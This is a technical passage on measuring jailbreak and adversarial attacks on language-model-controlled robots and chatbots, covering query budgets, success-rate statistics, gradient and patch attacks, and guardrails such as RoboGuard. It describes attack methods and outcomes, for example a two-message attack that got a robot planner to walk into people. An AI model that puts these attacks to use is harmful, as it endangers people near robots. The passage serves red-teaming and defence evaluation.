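Huang and colleagues also list heavy computation and the need for significant access among the limitations of attacks such as RoboPAIR. This describes the algorithm fairly, but these robots could be jailbroken with far less computation and access. Across the three robots, the in-context attack succeeded in 101 of 105 trials and the template in 94, compared with 105 for RoboPAIR. Neither fixed attack uses an attacker model or a judge, and each sends the target only one or two messages. A tester with a budget of two target queries per task would have found nearly all the successes that RoboPAIR found with up to ten rounds.

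For the Go2, the fixed attacks are also better evidence about an attacker without inside knowledge. The team adapted the template from a well-known jailbreaker's public video, and the second message of the in-context attack was an ordinary command. The team may have used what it had learned about the robot to choose the wording, but neither attack names any of the robot's functions. The fixed attacks' 34 and 31 are therefore more relevant than RoboPAIR's 35 to a buyer who wants to know what someone with the phone app and no system prompt could have done in 2024.

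Robey and colleagues also tried a one-message attack that does name the Go2's functions, and it succeeded in all 35 trials. That is only one more than the in-context attack, so knowing the action interface hardly changed the success rate. But it did make the possible harm worse, which a success rate doesn't measure. The same type of attack could get the planner to switch off obstacle avoidance, and the robot would then walk into whatever was in front of it.

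The small query budgets count only the queries sent once the wording was finished. Each robot had its own template, and someone had to write a second message for every task. The paper doesn't record how many versions the team tried first. An attacker also needs physical access to the Jackal and the Go2, which the authors consider a significant barrier and give as one reason why publishing the attack was unlikely to cause imminent catastrophe. The barrier is lower for someone who only wants to practise, since they could buy a Go2, which Robey says starts at about $3,500.

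In their discussion, Robey and colleagues question whether automated attacks like RoboPAIR are necessary, since the three robots, and probably many others in use, can't withstand even thinly disguised requests. They also call robots controlled by language models "fundamentally unaligned", even when nobody is trying to trick them. They say this is because harm from a robot depends on the situation. People tend to regard bomb-making instructions as harmful in any conversation, which gives chatbot developers a fairly clear target for training, whereas a command to walk forward is harmful only if someone is in the way.

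The planners usually refused direct requests that stated the harm, complying in only 9 of 105 trials, five of them on the stop-sign task. They mostly stopped refusing when the wording changed. On four of the seven Go2 tasks, the second message of the in-context attack was the same plain movement command. Such a command by itself arguably gives a planner no reason to refuse, but the planner still had the first request in its conversation history. In the collision task, the planner refused to walk into people one metre ahead, but when the attacker then asked only for the movement, the robot walked forward in all five trials.

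## Counting queries and reporting success against the count

On the Go2, the two-message attack and RoboPAIR had nearly equal success rates, but the rates don't show how many queries each attack used or which system received them. Testers can show this by counting the queries and reporting the success rate against the count. Most methods for doing so come from research on chatbots, where it is easy to send thousands of queries.

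### What to count

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets out counting rules for a comparison of 11 attacks on chatbots. Each response that the target generates independently counts as one target call (the same thing as a target query). This includes refusals, blocked replies and responses from a warm-up phase before the main attack. A batch request for ten samples counts as ten calls. Calls to the attacker model and the judge go into a separate record.

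A robot test needs more categories for counting queries, because an attacker may question the robot first, rehearse on another system, or have to start again after the robot gets stuck.

| Count | What it includes | Relation to the query budget B |
|---|---|---|
| Probing queries | Questions that the attacker asks the robot to learn about it, such as those that extract a system prompt | A one-off total, stated beside B |
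| Surrogate queries | Inputs to a stand-in, such as the same model on its developer's service | Outside B, with the name of the surrogate |
| Target queries | Inputs to the robot during the attack on one task, including any it refuses or mishears | These make up B |
| Attacker-model and judge calls | Calls to the models that write and score the prompts | Outside B |
| Repeats of a finished prompt | Further uses of a prompt after the search has ended | Inside B if one success among the repeats is enough; otherwise each repeat is a separate trial |
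| Physical retries | New runs after a fall, a blocked path or a lost connection | Inside B if the planner receives the instruction again |

Probing queries are the hardest of these to count. They go to the target, so He and colleagues' rule for warm-up responses would count them toward the budget. But an attacker extracts a system prompt once and then uses it for every task, so adding all the probing queries to each task's count would overstate the queries used. Leaving them out would make an attacker who had questioned the robot all day look the same as one who had just walked up to it. Reporting them once, as a separate total, avoids both problems.

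Under these rules, RoboPAIR's result on the Go2 may be 100 percent success with one target query, after up to ten surrogate queries per search and an unknown number of probing queries. A reader might misread the limit of ten rounds to mean 100 percent success within ten queries to the robot.

Some robots, such as the Jackal, also plan in several rounds after a single instruction. The attacker has still sent only one input, so it counts as one target query, and a tester interested in compute use can record the planner's extra calls separately. In a conversation, each message the attacker sends counts as a query. The protocol from He and colleagues doesn't yet cover conversations, since each target call contains only the current prompt. The two-message attack on the Go2 worked on a planner that still had the refused request in its history, so a robot test should also record when the tester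 cleared that history.

Query counts need to list repeats of a finished prompt separately from new prompts because the two measure different things. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the number of different prompts, N, from the number of times the attacker sends each one, M. Ten prompts sent once and one prompt sent ten times both use ten queries, but if the single prompt is weak, its weakness affects all ten. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks on language models, similarly separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it.

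Repeats count as separate tries only if they can end differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, had to rerun their chatbot experiments because they had sent the same prompt 100 times with the model's temperature, its randomness setting, at zero and a fixed random seed. The 100 responses amounted to one attempt. They reran everything at a higher temperature and now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses for each task by the number of tries. The median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main corrected experiments. A low ratio isn't always a fault, since a guardrail that blocks every try may return the same refusal each time. On a robot, the tester should run this check on the planner's output, because small differences in motion can make identical plans look like different attempts.

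### How one attempt can contain 392 queries

The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that only changes a chatbot's sampling settings, reported a success rate of 89 percent on a Llama 2 model. It reported 31 percent for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to build a string that the attacker adds to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measured different things. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. GCG got a single response to each request, using its final string.

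If each response has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, a set of 392 has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one harmful response. Reporting the best of K responses as one attempt therefore conceals K queries. The team suggests that a fairer comparison would also have taken the best of 392 from the 500 strings GCG produced during its search.

RoboPAIR does something similar on a smaller scale. It can fall back on its highest-scoring prompt, so a single trial can be the best of ten.

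Such an attack should be compared with the plain request, repeated as many times as the attack queries the target. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on a small Llama 2 chatbot, using 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. With 50 tries per request and a very high temperature, the plain wording succeeded at least once for 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88 percent with about the same number of tries, although under a different judge. For RoboPAIR, the equivalent baseline would be to send the plain request ten times per trial, but Robey and colleagues sent it once.

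Taking the best of many responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed responses, it will accept at least one of 100 failed responses about 63 percent of the time, and the test will record a false success. Robot tests produce few enough successes that a person can check every one.

### Counting the runs behind two simulator attacks

An attacker can also use queries in training, before the test begins. Two 2026 attacks on simulated robots show how much this can matter. Both make a robot fail at ordinary tasks, so they aren't jailbreaks, but a jailbreak developed the same way would raise the same problem in counting queries.

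In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make slight changes to the instructions that vision-language-action models receive. Their attack budget limits the attacker to four uses of its editing tools and 200 character edits per instruction. It doesn't count runs of the robot.

The attacker learned from how its edits affected a robot model called π0.5. Training covered 224 episodes, with eight episodes for each of seven tasks in each of four suites. The method needs one clean run of each episode for reference and several attacked runs to compare with each other. Even a single pass with two attacked runs per episode would take 672 runs, including the clean ones. The training description doesn't give the number of attacked runs per episode or the number of training steps, so the total is probably much higher. Wu and colleagues also trained three separate attackers,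 one for each kind of failure they intended to cause.

They then tested on three unfamiliar tasks per suite with five episodes each, or 60 episodes for each of six robot models. Average task success fell from 93.9 to 73.3 percent, and they report this 20.6-point drop as the attack success rate. For π0.5, the training runs were queries to the target model, although on other tasks. The other five models were not used in training, so π0.5 was a surrogate for them. Task success fell by 16.7 points on π0.5 and by 15.0 to 26.7 points on the others, which suggests that an attacker could train on one model and use the result on another.

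The search in Li and Jiang (2026), *AdvNav*, takes place during the attack itself. Their program adds a pattern resembling haze or dust to the camera images of a robot that is following directions through a building. Each round tries ten candidate patterns, and each candidate requires a complete run of the route. The program allows up to 20 rounds, so a single counted success can take as many as 200 runs. If each run counts as one target query, the attack's 49.7 percent success rate on the navigation model HAMT is a rate at B = 200.

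Li and Jiang report an average of 6.77 rounds, or about 68 runs, at roughly 32 seconds per round. This average probably covers only the successful searches, like the average of 23.7 queries that Chao and colleagues gave for PAIR. About half the attacks failed, and if those searches had all run for the full 20 rounds, they alone would have brought the average to about ten. The attack also needs more access than its black-box label suggests, because the attacker reads the probability that the model assigns to each possible move and measures how far from its goal the robot stopped.

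Li and Jiang show how success changes with the size of the search, using a random selection of 165 instructions. With ten candidates per round, the success rate was 38 percent after 10 rounds, 42 percent after 15, and 47 percent after both 20 and 25. With six candidates per round, it fell from 37 percent at 15 rounds to 35 percent at 20. Extra rounds can't undo a success within the same search, so the fall must come from chance differences between separate searches. Testers can avoid this by running each search once to the largest budget and recording the query on which it first succeeds.

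### ASR@B and average target calls

Those records are all that a tester needs for the two measures in Fair-ASR, as He and colleagues call their protocol. Let $s_i(B)$ equal one if the attack succeeds on task $i$ within $B$ target queries, and zero otherwise. For $n$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

The second measure is average target calls (ATC). Let $c_i(B)$ be the number of the query on which the attack first succeeds, or $B$ if it never does. Then

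$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B)$$

Suppose a tester attacks seven tasks with a budget of ten queries each. The attack succeeds on six tasks, at queries 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, and fails on the seventh. ASR@1 is two out of seven, or 29 percent, ASR@3 is 57 percent and ASR@10 is 86 percent. The attack makes 32 target calls in total, an average of 4.6 per task. Averaging over only the six successes would give 3.7, which makes the attack appear to need fewer queries because it leaves out the ten used on the failure.

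The two measures are connected. With ASR@0 equal to zero,

$$\mathrm{ATC}_B = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\left(1 - \mathrm{ASR@}b\right)$$

so the average is the area above the success curve. Readers who have the whole curve can work out the average, but the average doesn't allow them to recover the curve.

He et al. ran their main comparison on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard chatbot test set, with a budget of 100 target queries. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking of two attacks depended on how many queries they were allowed. At five queries, TAP, an automated search that branches into several candidate prompts and drops the weak ones, succeeded on 60.5 percent of requests. Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes random changes to spelling and capitalisation, succeeded on 43.5 percent. At 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0 percent against 91.5. A paper that compared TAP at five queries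 with Best-of-N at 100 would greatly exaggerate Best-of-N's advantage.

The table gives ASR@100 in percent for four of the attacks, with the average number of calls to the target in brackets. ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite each request and place it inside another task.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0 (27.4) | 71.0 (60.9) | 54.5 (64.2) | 81.3 (42.5) |
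| PAIR | 79.5 (28.5) | 30.5 (78.8) | 78.5 (29.2) | 60.8 (47.8) |
| TAP | 91.5 (16.2) | 22.5 (85.7) | 85.0 (27.5) | 70.3 (40.3) |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0 (2.5) | 97.0 (7.1) | 98.5 (3.8) | 98.7 (3.9) |

On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP used fewer queries on average, but Best-of-N had the higher final success rate. Which is the greater threat depends on how many attempts the target's owner would tolerate. At 100 queries, TAP beat Best-of-N easily on GPT-4o but lost badly on gpt-oss-120b, so the ranking also depends on the model.

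A single fixed, hand-written template succeeded on 62 percent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B at the first query, a rate that PAIR and Best-of-N didn't reach within ten queries. This agrees with the results on the three robots, where a template produced most of the jailbreaks that RoboPAIR found. He and colleagues send each template once at temperature zero, so an attack with eight templates ends after eight queries. They report its success rate at eight queries instead of repeating templates to reach a higher count.

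An attack that makes few calls to the target can still make many calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM, for example, may rewrite a request several times before the target receives anything. He and colleagues therefore plot target calls against attacker-model calls, and they find that no automated attack in the comparison makes the fewest of both. PAIR tends to need more target calls than ReNeLLM but fewer attacker-model calls.

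### Queries or computation

He and colleagues give three reasons for making target calls the main budget. Every black-box attack has to query the target, while only some use an attacker model or a judge. In practice, companies limit access to the target by setting quotas, and they may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. And anyone running the test can count the calls, even if the target model is private.

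Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for counting computation instead. Their argument comes from traditional computer security, which rates a system by the work needed to break it. They measure that work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A pass through a model takes roughly

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, where $N$ here is the number of parameters in the model and $L$ the number of tokens, or word fragments. Adding this up over the target, the attacker model and the judge puts very different attacks on one scale.

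Attacks that succeed within the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. On one model without safety training, three attacks all reached 100 percent success within ten steps. To reach 50 percent, a template attack needed an average of 9.2 trillion operations, PAIR 11.2 trillion and GCG 59.3 trillion. Each GCG step evaluates 128 candidate strings on the target model before the target generates a response. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the step as one query, but *AdversariaLLM* counts every forward pass through the model, which would turn ten steps into more than 1,280 queries. A report that gives a query count for such an attack has to state which rule it used.

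*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that if we count computation, an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak in a table appears to use none. He and colleagues object that the number of operations on a private model is mostly guesswork, and that two attacks with equal totals may expose the attacker to the target to very different degrees. Counting calls to the target also leaves out factors such as the length of each prompt and the labour of writing a template.

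When an attacker can only talk to the robot, target queries are the better main measure, because each one takes time to speak, happens within reach of the robot, and may attract attention. Computation matters more when the attacker has the model's weights, because the whole search can then run without the robot. The attacker may send the robot only one query, however long the search took.

### What repeated tries do to the success rate

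Suppose that each try at a task succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of what happened on earlier tries. One try fails with probability $1-p$, and $B$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^B$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^B$$

If $p$ is 0.1 on every task, the one-try success rate is 10 percent and ASR@10 is 65 percent.

Tasks are rarely equally hard, so the formula has to apply to each task separately before the tester takes the average:

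$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^B\right]$$

If $p$ is instead 0.2 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the one-try rate is still 10 percent, but ASR@10 is only 45 percent, and no number of tries can raise the success rate above 50 percent. For a given one-try rate, differences between tasks always lower ASR@10, because extra tries help less and less on a task that is already easy and not at all on one that is impossible.

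Plain requests to Dolphins had a one-try success rate of 14 percent. If all seven tasks had been equally easy, about 54 percent of them would have succeeded at least once in five tries. But only the stop-sign task ever succeeded, so the rate after five tries was still 14 percent, or one task in seven.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two defences on the chatbot Gemma-2-9B. The first stopped 99.8 percent of individual tries and the second stopped 95.6 percent. After 100 tries at each of 100 tasks, the first had failed on 12 tasks and the second on 10. If the second defence's failures had been spread evenly, nearly every task would have had at least one. They were presumably concentrated on a few tasks, while the first defence's rarer failures were scattered. A buyer who looked only at the share of tries stopped would have expected the first defence to protect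 many more tasks.

The reverse can happen when someone changes the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chatbot's one-try rate stayed near 20 percent across most sampling settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

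### When tries depend on each other

RoboPAIR and PAIR don't satisfy the assumption behind the formula, since each new prompt depends on the earlier failures. A more general version replaces $p$ with $h_b$, the probability that query $b$ succeeds given that every earlier query on the task has failed:

$$1-\prod_{b=1}^{B}(1-h_b)$$

$h_b$ rises if the search learns from its failures and falls if the attacker model keeps rewording the same bad idea. A tester can't tell from the first query which will happen, so they have to run the search to the budget they want to report.

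A whole search can still serve as the unit. If one RoboPAIR search succeeds with probability $q$ and the next starts from scratch, at least one of the two succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^2$, and together they use up to 20 queries. On a robot, though, one search may affect the next. The planner may retain the earlier conversation, the robot may have updated its map, or its owner may have noticed and switched it off. If a tester resets all of this between searches, the measured success rate is for an attacker who could do the same.

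### Forecasting from a small number of tries

Chatbot researchers have tried to predict the success rate at large budgets without paying for all the queries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that, for many models, the success rate after $N$ tries roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They used it to forecast results with a tenth of the samples.

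Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a law of this kind from the differences between tasks. (They also named their method SABER, but it has no connection with the attack on robot models.) They assume that the success probabilities of the tasks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At large $N$, the share of tasks that survive then shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A tester who has made $n$ tries per task can estimate $\alpha$ from the results and use

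$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If half the tasks have fallen after ten tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 100 tries is 80 percent.

With 100 tries on each of 159 requests, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. Whenever the simple formula missed in these tests, its estimate was too low, because it gives a request with no successes so far a probability of zero and assumes it will never succeed. But a request with a true success probability of 0.005 per try has about a 61 percent chance of no successes in 100 tries, and almost always succeeds at least once in 1,000.

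The same error is worse in robot tests, which may have five trials per task. A task with $p = 0.1$ shows no successes in five tries 59 percent of the time. For budgets no larger than the number of tries already made, there is an exact alternative. If a task has $k$ successes in $M$ independent tries, the probability that a random selection of $N$ of them includes a success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

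When two of five tries succeed, drawing two of those tries at random without replacement gives an estimated 70 percent chance of success within two tries. The simple formula, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 64 percent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use the without-replacement estimate for all their success curves.

Biroli disputes the power law. He ran Best-of-N attacks on five open models and found that the exponent changes as the number of tries grows. His own model gives each request a basic level of safety and each variation of it a random barrier to overcome. It predicted success rates at 10,000 variations from results with up to 100. In this model, the attacker's failures eventually fall faster than any fixed power law, so a forecast with a constant exponent would underestimate the attacker's success at very large budgets. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* had already noted a slight bend in that direction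 for GPT-4o.

Neither forecasting method is much help yet for robots. Both assume independent tries, and Biroli explicitly excludes searches such as PAIR. Both also need many tasks. When Feng and colleagues used 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points, and seven robot tasks would give a far less certain estimate of how difficulty varies. A robot tester who wants to report a success rate at ten queries should measure it by sending ten queries instead of forecasting it.

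### How certain a small test can be

RoboPAIR's 35 successes in 35 trials are compatible with any true success rate from 90 to 100 percent. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect result is $p^{35}$. That chance falls to 2.5 percent at $p = 0.90$, which is the lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent interval.

But the 35 trials came from seven tasks, with five trials each. If trials on the same task nearly always end the same way, the test has only seven independent results, and setting $p^7$ to 0.025 gives an interval with a lower end of 59 percent. The first interval is suitable for a claim about those seven tasks, but a claim about harmful tasks in general needs an interval closer to the second. Even that interval assumes the seven tasks are a random sample, although the researchers chose them.

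Another common method is to resample the tasks at random many times and see how much the rate varies. Ehghaghi and colleagues do this with their chatbot requests. It doesn't work when every task succeeds or every task fails, because each resample gives the same rate and the interval has zero width. Exact intervals still work in these cases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use them for attacks that succeeded on none of 100 tasks, where the upper end is 3.6 percent.

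A result of zero successes is easy to overinterpret when the attacker had only one try per trial. Suppose a robot refuses all 35 single tries across seven tasks. The exact confidence interval still allows a success rate of $p = 0.10$ per try, and an attacker with that rate on every task would succeed on about 65 percent of tasks within ten independent tries. If trials on the same task always have the same outcome, retrying doesn't help the attacker, but the 35 trials then provide only seven independent failures, which are compatible with a success rate of up to 41 percent across tasks.

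Thirty-five independent searches that each fail after ten queries are much stronger evidence. They put an upper limit of 10 percent on ASR@10 itself, whether or not the attack learns from its failures. Single tries could support the same limit only if every try had the same chance of success, and about 350 of them would all have to fail. That is the same number of queries as the 35 searches use.

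## Testing with full access to the model

A query budget hardly restricts an attacker who has a copy of the model, since they can test attacks on the copy and use its gradients to guide the search. In many tests with full access, the attacker can also see the defence, including a guardrail's rules and its reasons for rejecting a plan.

These advantages don't always come together. Downloading an open model, for example, reveals nothing about a guardrail that the manufacturer has added.

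The usual argument for testing with full access to the model is that a robot that withstands a well-equipped attacker should also withstand a poorly equipped one. That inference depends on how strong the tested attack was, and results on vision-language-action models suggest that testers can easily overestimate its strength.

### Gradient attacks on text and images

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of a chatbot defence, describes the search behind GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text. In each round, the program uses the gradient to estimate which replacement words or word fragments would help most at each position in the added string. It then tests a random batch of these replacements on the model and keeps the best one. The tests are necessary because a word can't change by a small amount, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of a replacement's effect.

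On a chatbot, the search is for a string that makes a compliant answer more likely. A vision-language-action model produces motion, so the attacker has to target the motion. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes a version of GCG that searched for text that increased the error in the model's predicted actions. The average failure rate was 79 percent. Attacks in the study succeeded more often the further the altered instruction moved from its original meaning, so some of the failures may come from spoiling the instruction, which an attacker could do without gradients.

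A patch attack adds a picture to what the robot's camera sees. Colours, unlike words, can change gradually, so the program can follow the gradient directly. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used this method to make a robot arm perform an action the attacker chooses, such as staying still, whenever the patch is in view. Their program adds noise to an ordinary picture, then has an image-generating model remove the noise step by step. At each step, it pastes the unfinished patch into a batch of camera frames, measures how far the robot model's actions are from the chosen action, and adjusts the patch to bring them closer. Using many frames at once produces a single patch that works across tasks.

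The team also ran the attack without gradients, using only the actions that the model returned. At each step, the program had to estimate how to adjust the patch by trying 2,048 variations of it. Over 100 steps, that comes to 204,800 queries per patch, or more if each frame in the batch counts as a query. With gradients, the attack reached a high success rate within minutes on a single processor.

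The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that failed on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for robot arms. OpenVLA and π0-FAST are vision-language-action models with public weights. TMA is an earlier patch attack.

| Condition | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 39.5 | 20.8 |
| TMA without gradients | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| TMA with gradients | 99.8 | 58.0 |
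| Han and colleagues without gradients | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Han and colleagues with gradients | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Han and colleagues count every failed run as a success for the attack, including runs that would have failed anyway. On OpenVLA, an ordinary picture already produced an attack success rate of 39.5 percent, and TMA without gradients added almost nothing to that. Gradients raised the newer attack's rate on OpenVLA by 14 points. On π0-FAST, the newer attack reached 100 percent both with and without gradients, so that result can't show whether gradients help.

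In a separate test, the version without gradients had a success rate of 49 percent with 12,800 queries per patch and 100 percent with the full 204,800. The tasks in that test were probably easier than those included in the 86 percent average. Han and colleagues call this version black-box because it doesn't need the model's weights, but the attacker still has to submit images to the model and read its numerical actions, and a visitor standing in front of a robot can do neither. Even with that access, the full budget would take 57 hours per patch at one query per second.

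A patch also has to work when printed. Han and colleagues showed a real arm freezing when the patch entered the camera's view and resuming when they removed it, but this was a demonstration on one task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports success rates for a real arm running OpenVLA, with 50 trials per condition. A printed patch 18 centimetres wide reduced task success from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another.

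An attacker who has the weights still needs to place the patch well. On robots with several cameras, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object reduced task success by 14 to 19 points when one camera could see it, and by 31 to 40 points when three could. A tester who pastes the patch into every image assumes the attacker has physical access as well as full access to the model, so the access profile should include both.

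All these attacks make a robot fail or freeze during an ordinary task, so their failure rates aren't comparable with RoboPAIR's success rates. They are still the best evidence of what gradient-based attacks can do to a robot.

### Why a low white-box rate is not a ceiling

Suppose a tester gives an attacker full access to the model and measures a success rate of 3 percent. The tester can conclude that a stranger with no special access would succeed at most 3 percent of the time only if two premises hold.

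The first premise is that extra access never hurts the best possible attacker, who can always ignore it. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{weak}}$ be the set of attacks available with little access and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}$ the set available with full access. Every attack in the first set is also in the second, so

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{weak}}} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

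This is sound if the tasks, query budget and definition of success are the same for both attackers, and the attacker with full access can do everything the weaker one can. Someone who has the weights but can only type commands is not strictly stronger than a visitor who can put up a sign, so testing against the first provides little evidence about the second.

The second premise is that the tested attack comes close to the best one. The tester has measured only one particular attack, $\hat{a}$, and all that follows is

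$$\mathrm{ASR}(\hat{a}) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

The weak attacker's best success rate and the measured white-box rate are both limited by the rate of the best possible white-box attack, but either could be higher than the other. If the best attack's success rate is $\varepsilon$ higher than the tested one's, the weak attacker's rate can be at most the measured rate plus $\varepsilon$, and testers rarely know how large $\varepsilon$ is.

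Testing with gradients can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. On π0-FAST, a tester who ran TMA with gradients would have reported a white-box rate of 58 percent, yet Han and colleagues reached 100 percent without gradients. The gap was smaller for the text attacks in *When Alignment Fails*, where the gradient attack averaged 79 percent and a fixed suffix of random code reached 83 percent. Anyone could add that suffix to an instruction without seeing the model.

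Testers can reduce this problem with little extra effort by including the weaker attacks in the white-box test. If they run the templates, the plain requests and the black-box searches alongside the gradient attack, and count a task as jailbroken when any of them succeeds, the white-box rate can't be lower than that of any weaker attack they tried. The combined test uses more queries, all of which have to count toward its budget. It still doesn't rule out a better attack that nobody has thought of.

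A high white-box rate is easier to interpret, since a single working attack proves that the weakness exists, though not that an attacker with less access could find it. For example, TMA failed almost completely on OpenVLA without access to the gradients.

### What AuthGuard-R proves and what its trials tested

A mathematical proof can replace the second premise, because it covers every attack that fits its assumptions. Chepuri and Srivastava give one for AuthGuard-R. The operator cryptographically signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and a deterministic program compares each proposed action with the list. The proof shows that an attacker who fully controls the planner still can't get an unauthorised action past this check. It assumes that the signatures are secure, the program applies the policy correctly, and the program's information about the robot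 is accurate.

One reason for white-box testing is that a defence should not depend on hiding how it works, a principle cryptographers have long applied to ciphers. Comparing access levels can also show which information helps attackers. If they do much better once they see the reasons for rejection, those messages are probably leaking useful information.

Chepuri and Srivastava's preliminary trials include no gray-box or white-box results. The researchers ran 240 live trials, 60 for each combination of two planners and two attacks. The first attack presented the planner with a fixed false observation, such as a printed notice, and made it more forceful over at most three rounds. In the adaptive attack, a second model revised the false observation based on the planner's previous reply. The second model had no access to the policy or the reasons for rejection, so this attack is closest to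 the black-box level.

The planners proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. If those trials were independent, the check itself could still have a failure rate of up to 3.3 percent. Seeing the planner's replies did not reliably help the attacker. On the planner Qwen2.5 7B, the fixed attack produced unauthorised proposals in 50 of 60 trials and the adaptive attack in 36. The best possible attacker would have reused the fixed wording whenever it worked better, but a real attacker model may not.

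A smaller experiment comes closer to the attacker in the proof. Chepuri and Srivastava bypassed the planner and gave the check 11 unauthorised actions they had written by hand, as an attacker with complete control of the planner could. The check rejected all 11. But Chepuri and Srivastava also designed the defence, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as they intended.

One early trial exposed a gap in the signed policy. The robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the policy left out that condition, so the check accepted the action without it. After the authors added the condition, the check rejected the same action. The proof was still valid in the first case, because it guarantees only that the robot follows the policy as signed. A tester with full access should therefore look for errors in the policy as well as ways past the check.

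### RoboGuard at four levels of access

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* comes closest to a controlled test of how access affects attacks on a robot system, because its attacks on RoboGuard differed only in the information given to the attacker model. In this paper, "white-box" access means extra text in the attacker model's prompt, rather than access to weights or gradients.

| Attack | What the attacker model received | Tokens per attack | ASR |
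|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A general description of the guardrail, and whether it rejected the plan | 20,471 | 2.5% |
| Gray-box, map | The same, plus the robot's map | 24,524 | 2.9% |
| Gray-box, guardrail | The black-box information, plus the safety rules, the guardrail's reasoning and its verdict on each action | 52,516 | 3.8% |
| White-box | All of the above | 36,446 | 5.2% |

Even the black-box attacker had instructions explaining how the guardrail turns general rules into specific constraints on the robot. They also warned that fictional framing would not work and advised it to look for places on the map that the guardrail had not flagged. An outsider would have had to discover all this, so the 2.5 percent may overstate what a true black-box attacker could achieve. Providing this information also makes the difference between the lowest and highest levels of access smaller than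 the labels suggest.

Each attack used 15 language-model queries over five rounds. That suggests three calls per round, to the attacker model, the planner and the judge, so the budget was probably five target queries per task. Both attackers used the same number of queries, but the one that saw the guardrail's reasoning used more than twice as many tokens as the black-box one.

The counts behind these rates are only about 5, 6, 8 and 11 successes. If access made no difference, a gap as large as that between 5 and 11 would occur by chance about one time in five. A test for a steady trend across all four levels is a little more suggestive, with a probability of about 11 percent. Both calculations treat the 210 evaluations per attack as independent, although they come from ten wordings of each of seven tasks in three environments. The researchers describe the increase as marginal.

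A tester would need around 800 evaluations per attack to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 2.5 and 5.2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. An easier option is to compare the attacks task by task, since all four were tested on the same prompts and environments. If the white-box attacker succeeded on every task that the black-box attacker did and on six more, the evidence for an effect would be much stronger than it is from the totals alone.

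Changing the guardrail had a clearer effect than changing the attacker's access. In the office-building environments, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3 percent of evaluations against the normal version of RoboGuard. When the researchers stopped the guardrail's language model from reasoning step by step before writing its constraints, the rate rose to 12.8 percent. When they also made that model's output more random, the rate reached 25.7 percent.

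The rate against RoboGuard could be higher than 5.2 percent. Sampling error alone allows a true rate of up to about 9 percent for this attack, and the attacker had only five rounds to adapt. The attacker could read the robot's map but not change it. RoboGuard derives its constraints from the map, and its designers acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. None of the four access levels covers an attacker who can hide an object from the robot's camera or make it look like something else.

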